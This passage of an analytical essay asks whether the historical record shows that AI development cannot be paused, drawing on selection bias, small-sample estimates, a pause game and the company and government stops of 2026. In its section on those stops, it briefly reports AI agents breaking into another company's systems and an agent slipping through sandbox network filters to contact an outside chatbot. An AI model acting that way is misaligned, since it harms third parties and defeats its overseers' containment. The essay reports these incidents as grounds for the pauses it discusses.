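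The calculation gives the claim some support. Only the product of r and v matters, so if people forgo half of all candidates, an empty record is as unlikely at a visibility of 0.2 as in the top row of the table. Even a fairly poor record can therefore count against the idea that refusal is common. But an empty record does little to show whether refusal is impossible or just rare, even when the record is complete. If people forgo 2 per cent of candidates, a complete record of 30 candidates will still show no refusals 55 per cent of the time.

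The 24 successes don't show that the 48 per cent bound is too high, because the total of 30 candidates is an assumption and nobody has counted them. If there were 30, people can have forgone at most six, but if there were 100, they could have forgone as many as 76.

### Counting attempts

Even the corrected model counts every candidate technology as a test of whether people can refuse one. Hardly anyone wanted to stop the electric motor, so its spread is poor evidence of what would have happened if people had tried.

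Researchers who study why something happens also need negative cases, in which it did not happen. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises them to use only negative cases in which it was possible. Two medieval kingdoms that had never heard of each other, for example, cannot help explain why wars break out. By the same reasoning, a test of whether people can forgo a technology worldwide should include only technologies that somebody seriously tried to stop worldwide.

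There have been very few such attempts. These three come closest:

- The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put fission under international control, not ended it.
- Some opponents of recombinant DNA in the 1970s wanted to stop all the research, but the scientists' own worldwide appeal was only for a pause on certain experiments.
- Several governments have passed laws against new petrol and diesel cars, which would end one use of the combustion engine in some places.

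A generous historian could count these as three attempts without a success. The upper bound on the probability that an attempt succeeds is then about 63 per cent, because at that rate three failures in a row would still happen 5 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/5, or 20 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an upper bound of 100 per cent, which shows why Eypasch and colleagues reserve that shortcut for larger samples.

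A strict historian would say that nobody has ever made a serious attempt to end a candidate technology permanently and everywhere. On that count there are no trials, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is just its starting assumption.

The choice of starting assumption also matters more when there are so few trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different assumptions meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers when an event has never happened. Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, while a common alternative adds half of each. For three attempts with no successes, the alternative gives 12.5 per cent instead of Laplace's 20.

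An outcome can also be more possible in some cases than in others. *Appendix F*, a note on choosing negative cases for a study with probabilistic hypotheses, says that Mahoney and Goertz's rule works best with theories that sort cases into types, and that the study had to adapt it. One adaptation here would be to count a half-hearted attempt as half a trial. Three such attempts would then count as 1.5 trials, which raises the upper bound to about 86 per cent.

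There is a good reply to this whole approach, which is that the lack of attempts is itself informative. Perhaps people do not try to stop general-purpose technologies because the benefits are too attractive, in which case throwing out the untested cases throws out the main reason for expecting the next technology to go ahead. The answer is to separate two probabilities:

r = t × s

where t is the probability that somebody makes a serious attempt and s is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If people seriously tried to stop 3 candidates out of 30, t is about 10 per cent, and r will be low even if s is high. With an s of 50 per cent, for example, r is only 5 per cent.

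A forecaster who knows nothing about whether anyone will try to stop a technology should use r, and the long list of adoptions is relevant to r. Once an attempt is under way, the forecaster should use s. The claim that nobody can stop such a technology, however hard they try, is also about s, and there are at most a few trials from which to estimate it.

### Selecting cases by outcome

Political scientists have long warned about samples like the list of twenty-four. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows what can happen when researchers choose cases because they share an outcome. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped economies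 grow.

Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. In a small group of East Asian countries, repression appeared to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow-growing countries, the figure was 7 per cent, and the relationship was slightly negative. Governments in poor, stagnant countries had repressed their workers just as often.

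The East Asian result is the more useful warning here. Those countries were chosen because specialists in the region knew them best, not because of their growth rates. But the region had grown unusually fast, at 5.2 per cent a year compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America, so choosing by region had much the same effect as choosing by growth. Lists of general-purpose technologies have a similar flaw. Economists compiled them to explain growth, not to prove that restraint fails, but the lists select for technologies that nobody stopped.

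Journalists' histories often select cases in the same way. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* discusses a Venetian scribe who campaigned against printing in the 1470s, the Luddites who broke textile machines in England in the 1810s, and the alarm over radio and television. It predicts that economic opposition to AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". Every technology in the article spread. The opponents were also weak. Active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, in an industry that employed as many as a million people, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. This is reasonable evidence that displaced workers rarely stop a machine that most other people want, but it is not evidence about what governments can stop, because the British government defended the machines.

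Geddes could correct the error because the World Bank had figures for the slow-growing countries. Nobody has comparable data on stopped technologies, and even a complete list of existing technologies would not solve the problem. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that studies covering all existing countries can still be biased if the factor under study helped decide which countries survived. Likewise, if strong opposition stops some technologies, those that remain will tend to be ones that faced weak opposition or overcame it, and opposition will look less effective than it was.

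Collier and Mahoney (1996) caution in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes about selection bias sometimes turn out to be disagreements over what the outcome is and which cases to compare. That happens in this debate too. A critic who points to candidate technologies stopped early and a defender who points to electricity and computing may both be right about their own set of cases.

### Adding one or two counterexamples

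The calculations so far assume that nobody has found a convincing refusal. The next table shows the results if we accept one or two. One calculation adds them to the list of twenty-four technologies, and the other adds them to the three failed attempts. Upper bounds are in brackets.

| Accepted refusals | Estimate from listed technologies | Estimate from serious attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/26, or 4% (12%) | 1/5, or 20% (63%) |
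| One | 2/27, or 7% (18%) | 2/6, or 33% (75%) |
| Two | 3/28, or 11% (22%) | 3/7, or 43% (81%) |

On a strict coding, no case qualifies and the top row applies. A generous coder might accept fission and OGAS as partial refusals, even though people still use fission and only one government turned down OGAS. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by one of the researchers on the AI Impacts project, describes both nuclear power and geoengineering as long-term pauses that existing institutions have already achieved. Geoengineering has too few uses to be a candidate, so that coding adds at most one case to the table.

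A single clear case would disprove hypothesis A, which says that people cannot forgo a candidate, but it would change a forecast much less. The estimate from listed technologies would rise only from 4 to 7 per cent, which is still consistent with a forecast of "almost never".

Each counterexample counts for more when refusals are hard to see. If 30 candidates produced one visible refusal and every refusal was visible, the natural estimate of r is 1/30, or about 3 per cent. If only one refusal in five was visible, that one case probably stands for about five, and the estimate rises to 17 per cent. This multiplication can overstate r, though, because researchers such as Maas have searched specifically for refusals, which makes visibility higher in their lists than in ordinary histories, and because any case counted by mistake is multiplied too.

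A doubtful case can be counted as a probability between zero and one. Suppose a historian gives each of three disputed cases a 20 per cent chance of being a genuine refusal, and treats the cases as independent. The chance that at least one is genuine is then about 49 per cent, so the historian can reasonably reject each proposed counterexample individually and still be unsure that there are none.

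The strength of the temptation matters too. AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* notes that it is unclear who could have captured the value at stake in the three cases the group investigated, so the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. A country that turns down a benefit it would have had to share with the whole world has resisted much less than one that turns down a fortune it could have kept, and only the second would be a close precedent for a technology whose owner can profit from it.

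### The anthropic shadow

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas compares the difficulty of seeing past restraint with the anthropic shadow, a proposed bias in estimates of extinction risk. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record makes catastrophes that kill everyone look rarer than they are, because nobody can find one in their own past.

In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Among the histories in which humans survive, the share that include an eruption is

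(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

or about 9 per cent. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. If no one could survive an eruption, survivors would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. If deadly eruptions were common, humanity would probably not have lasted this long, so our survival is evidence that they are rare. Thomas calculates that the two effects cancel out, and that over a long enough period the observed frequency of eruptions is a good guide to the true frequency. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also uses a Bayesian argument to reject the supposed bias.

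This criticism seems right about volcanoes, because a fatal eruption kills the people who would have recorded it, but it does not apply to technologies. If people had forgone half of all candidate technologies, there would still be historians, and their lists of general-purpose technologies would still contain only successes. The existence of historians is therefore no evidence that refusals are rare.

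One of Thomas's examples fits the technologies better. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack could not have been in the group. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, the diet would look very good. A list of famous technologies is like the group of centenarians. A list of candidates taken from the documents of 1900, with every outcome followed up, would be like the group chosen young. If people had adopted every technology on that list, the claim would have real support.

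The two problems also differ because a historian can find a cancelled project in an archive, but no researcher can find a catastrophe that killed all our ancestors. The argument about technologies therefore relies only on ordinary survivorship bias, and it holds even if the critics of the anthropic shadow are right.

### No evidence for feasibility

Correcting for selection weakens the evidence that people cannot forgo a general-purpose technology, but provides no evidence that they can. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that restraint is impossible, because of the profits at stake or the rivalry between states, should remain so after learning that the record is uninformative. Geddes likewise concluded only that the five fast-growing countries gave no good reason to think that repressing labour affects growth. Her larger sample did not prove that it has no effect.

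For the same reason, critics of the claim should not treat the upper bounds as forecasts. A bound of 63 per cent means that three failures are too few to rule out a success rate that high, but three failures would be more likely if the rate were 1 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when people feed them into later decisions. It recommends starting from everything one knows and keeping the full range of uncertainty, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For an attempt to stop a technology, that knowledge would include what a defector stands to gain and how easily others could detect the work, which a count of past refusals does not show.

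## Apply the result to pausing AI

Forecasting what will happen to AI from this history requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for the new one. The choice also determines how much the missing cases matter.

### Which reference class AI belongs to

More than a billion people use AI, so we can already see that it is general-purpose. If governments abolished it tomorrow, historians would have plenty of evidence of what it had been used for. Survivorship bias hides technologies that were stopped early, so it offers little support for giving up AI as it exists. The closest precedents are electricity and the combustion engine after they had spread, and no society seems to have chosen to do without a technology like that.

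Many proposals would instead halt systems much more capable than today's, which nobody has built yet. Their supporters can argue that such systems are a separate candidate at an early stage, like the computer in 1950. These systems could have wide uses, and governments could make a single decision about them, such as limiting the size of training runs. If governments did stop them, reference books would still list AI as "adopted", and few people would think of the missing systems as a general-purpose technology that humanity gave up. The record may already omit cases of this kind. Aviation counts as adopted, although high costs and noise restrictions have kept airlines from carrying passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003.

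The opposing view is that a better model is the same technology at a later stage. Continuing improvement is part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, and economists don't treat each generation of computer chips as a new one. Anyone who splits AI by capability should split computing that way too, and every generation of chips that went ahead would then count as another technology that wasn't forgone. There is also no obvious place to divide existing AI from the next model, since developers build each model with much the same methods and equipment as the one before.

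I would be wrong to treat the choice as all or nothing, because each view is right about something different.

A halt at this stage would probably be missing from the historical record, as the view that more capable systems are a separate candidate implies. But halting would be as hard as the view that they are a continuation suggests, because AI companies already have the chips, staff, investors and users, whereas in 1950 there were only a handful of computers and hardly any customers to object.

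### The argument from incentives

Many people who think a pause is impossible have a reason that does not depend on counting past technologies. They argue that somebody will go ahead because more capable AI would be very valuable to whoever had it, rivals would gain from any delay, and nothing else could substitute for it. This argument would be just as strong if history contained no general-purpose technologies, so correcting the count does not weaken it.

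In a simple illustrative game, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to pause AI. The numbers are invented, and A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains one more point by going ahead, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

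The result depends on the payoffs, which governments can change. Suppose a country caught breaking an agreement loses 5 points. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching it, the expected penalty is 1 point, which cancels the gain from going ahead. If the chance is any higher, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. So the argument shows that an unenforced pause would be fragile, and the important questions are how likely violations are to be caught and how heavily they are penalised.

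Whether a joint pause can last also depends on how dangerous the countries think going ahead is. Suppose both countries believe that if either goes ahead, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would take 50 points from each. This lowers each country's expected payoff by 5 points in every outcome except the joint pause. If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and −1 by going ahead, so A should pause. If B goes ahead, A gets −5 by pausing and −4 by going ahead, so A should go ahead too. A joint pause can now last without penalties, but only while each side trusts the other to keep to it.

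Leaders who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game they are in. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. That week he had also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI. Sharing information is far less than a pause, but it could affect what each side believes about the risk.

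### What survives of the Mechanize essay

The Mechanize essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil combines this argument with a historical one. Their evidence of simultaneous invention still shows that one company cannot prevent a technology by declining to build it. Their claim that quick, overwhelming advantages defeat restraint also holds as a claim about incentives. But their list of inventions that went ahead does not show that nobody can change the future of technology.

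The essay is also less hostile to delay than its title suggests. Barnett and colleagues write, in a passage quoted in Drago's *Technocalvinism*, that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution" or leave it to others. If people can hasten a technology, its timing is not fixed, and a pause is a decision about timing. They could answer that one company can hasten it only slightly, and that delaying it would require everyone to cooperate.

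Luke Drago makes several objections. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users, so he has a commercial interest in this dispute, as do the people he disagrees with.

Societies with the same knowledge do not always develop the same technologies. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts, and the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas' backs. Drago thinks a lack of suitable animals cannot fully explain this, since people can push wheelbarrows. These examples count against the idea that every society follows the same path. They are weaker evidence about AI, because neither society faced a rival that used carts, while today's AI developers watch one another closely and can copy what works.

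Drago also argues that people can steer technology, and gives renewable energy as his main example. Governments and investors supported it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it became much cheaper as production grew. This example fits the Mechanize essay's own condition better than he suggests, because solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity. But it also shows that policy can produce a substitute. Restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons did this too, by encouraging firms to find replacements. A government that wanted to restrain one kind of AI could likewise pay for alternatives.

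Drago's alternatives are tools that help people work, and powerful systems for narrow tasks such as predicting protein shapes. Barnett and colleagues reply that systems able to replace workers completely will be more competitive in the long run. Drago partly accepts this risk and says he cannot guarantee that his approach would work. His case looks strongest where a narrow tool does most of what people want, as in some areas of medicine, and weaker where customers mainly want to avoid paying for human labour.

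His most serious charge is that the essay's position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders infer whether a technology offered a decisive advantage from whether people developed it. That reasoning would make the claim empty, but Barnett and colleagues can avoid it by judging the advantage beforehand, as they have done with AI. They predict that AI will bring large and rapid gains that nothing else can provide. If the leading countries agreed with that forecast and still held back for several decades, the essay's position would have been proved wrong.

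Drago adds that the AI industry is a product of steering. Google published the research behind today's language models, OpenAI began as a non-profit with wealthy donors, and many people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks these choices brought advanced AI forward by decades. Even if he is right, one determined funder can speed a technology up, whereas slowing it down requires the cooperation of everyone able to build it. For the most advanced AI, that may still be a fairly small number of companies and governments.

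Another objection to the essay is that humanity could get better at coordinating. Past failures do not show that better monitoring, or AI that helps people negotiate, would also fail. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the future is already determined. But new institutions can take decades to earn trust, and AI may advance much faster. A pause could give them that time, though people would have to organise it through existing institutions.

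### Technologies that could raise output tenfold

Two of the three people who wrote the Mechanize essay had been more cautious two years earlier. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year, and considered regulation as one possible obstacle. They wrote that the historical record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold is sparse because "few, if any, such technologies have previously been developed".

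The closest comparisons found were the farming methods of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows of an organised attempt to stop farming. Britain's failed ban on exporting industrial machinery was an attempt to keep the technology to itself rather than forgo it.

With so few cases, we should be less confident in predictions in either direction. Even if we count Britain's ban as a failed attempt, it rules out almost nothing, because the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of success is still 95 per cent. Without it, there are no attempts to learn from. Supporters of a pause also have no success to cite. Human cloning, genetically modified crops and chlorofluorocarbons were restrained, but they offered far smaller gains than AI might, so the same restraint may not extend to AI.

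Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that regulation was "unlikely" to block explosive growth, though they did not rule it out. They thought nuclear arms control was a better model for AI than the regulation of nuclear energy, because advanced AI could bring both enormous wealth and a military advantage. Governments do coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly. Erdil and Besiroglu were also asking whether regulation could hold growth down for several decades, which is much harder than pausing for a few years, and they accepted that regulation might cause delay.

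Erdil and Besiroglu's account of costs helps explain why the length of a pause matters. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of computing power, which makes the training easier to detect, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing required halves every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued through a pause, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $300 million to $450 million after one year and about $2.5 million to $19 million after five.

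Inspectors could probably track the few organisations able to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but they would find it much harder to watch everyone with a few million. The trends might slow if the pause also covered research or chip production, but that would make the pause larger and more intrusive. So the incentive argument is stronger against a pause of several decades than against one of a year or two.

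### The stops of 2026

The inference from "never forgone" to "cannot be paused" is easier to test now than in 2025, because several parts of AI development stopped and restarted in 2026.

| When | What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| Summer, announced in August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Two weeks |
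| Summer, announced around the start of September | Training of unreleased Anthropic models | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |

The June case was the only one that a government imposed. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the models. The controls therefore restricted existing products but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. The case still shows that a government generally opposed to slowing AI down can remove a leading system from the market.

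OpenAI's summer pause affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during security tests, and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Under a rule introduced afterward, staff must pause a training run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

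The companies do not seem to have agreed on when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July. The 1974 appeal on recombinant DNA, by contrast, asked scientists everywhere to put off the same experiments.

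The September pause began after an agent in a sealed test environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the pause. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. The company told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon.

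These stops refute the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, and each held back some of its most valuable work for a time. The stops also show that a company can halt development without withdrawing the AI its customers already use.

These pauses are much weaker evidence about a long, worldwide pause. Each lasted weeks, affected one company and left its rivals free to continue. The pauses that companies chose themselves were also partly ordinary risk management, since an AI developer loses money and trust if its agents attack other businesses. Similarly, regulators grounded one type of aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, for many months from 2019 after two crashes, but this did not show that they could stop all aviation.

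Short stops would be fairly likely whether or not a long pause is feasible. Suppose someone thinks a five-year international pause has a 30 per cent chance of being feasible, and that stops like these would have a 90 per cent chance of happening if it is and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing such stops should raise their estimate to about 36 per cent.

### Proposals for longer waits

Several people in the industry have asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask for an immediate halt.

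Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Yet he wants the law to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors. His proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models.

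A compulsory wait pauses one use of a model, even though Amodei rejects a general pause. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop and no other useful work happens during the wait. Four generations would take 24 months without waits, about 32 to 36 months with waits of 60 to 90 days, and just under 26 months with 14-day waits. Developers would probably use some of the waiting time to prepare, so the real delay would be shorter.

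*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a conditional pause, in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each agreed threshold of capability. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. It argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to change the incentives, as a penalty does in the game above.

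*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. The stops of 2026 prove him right about short, voluntary pauses. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might still want a law, because it could accept a delay only if the delay also applied to its rivals. Sacks also assumes that companies could slow AI down, which conflicts with the claim that nobody can.

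He later called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of this distrust but supports regulation. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because rules change what is profitable. Both criticisms are about who should control a slowdown and who would gain from it. They are good reasons to examine a proposal's details, but they don't show that a slowdown would fail.

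The political obstacles are more immediate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says new members want strict rules. But a compulsory American pause is unlikely in the near future, because any law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. This obstacle comes from the current government, and the history of steam would not have helped anyone predict it.

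### How far each wording should move an undecided reader

Someone undecided about a pause should give very little weight to the strong claim that nobody can forgo a candidate general-purpose technology and that attempts to pause AI are therefore futile. The historical record is hardly enough to tell whether forgoing one is impossible or just rare, and the events of 2026 contradict the most literal reading of the claim that pausing is futile.

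The moderate wording, that people have rarely or never forgone a candidate that offered large and early advantages, deserves more weight. It should make a reader more doubtful that a permanent, worldwide ban on more capable AI would last, mainly because of the incentives and the falling cost of training. It should make the reader only slightly more doubtful about a pause of a year or two. The reader should still ask how supporters of that pause would detect cheating and what would happen to anyone they caught.

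The weak wording, that no society has given up a technology already used across most of its economy, should count heavily against any plan to remove today's AI from general use. But it should make almost no difference to someone considering a halt to more capable systems, because that would leave existing AI in place. None of the three wordings helps a reader decide whether the dangers of going ahead outweigh the benefits a pause would postpone.
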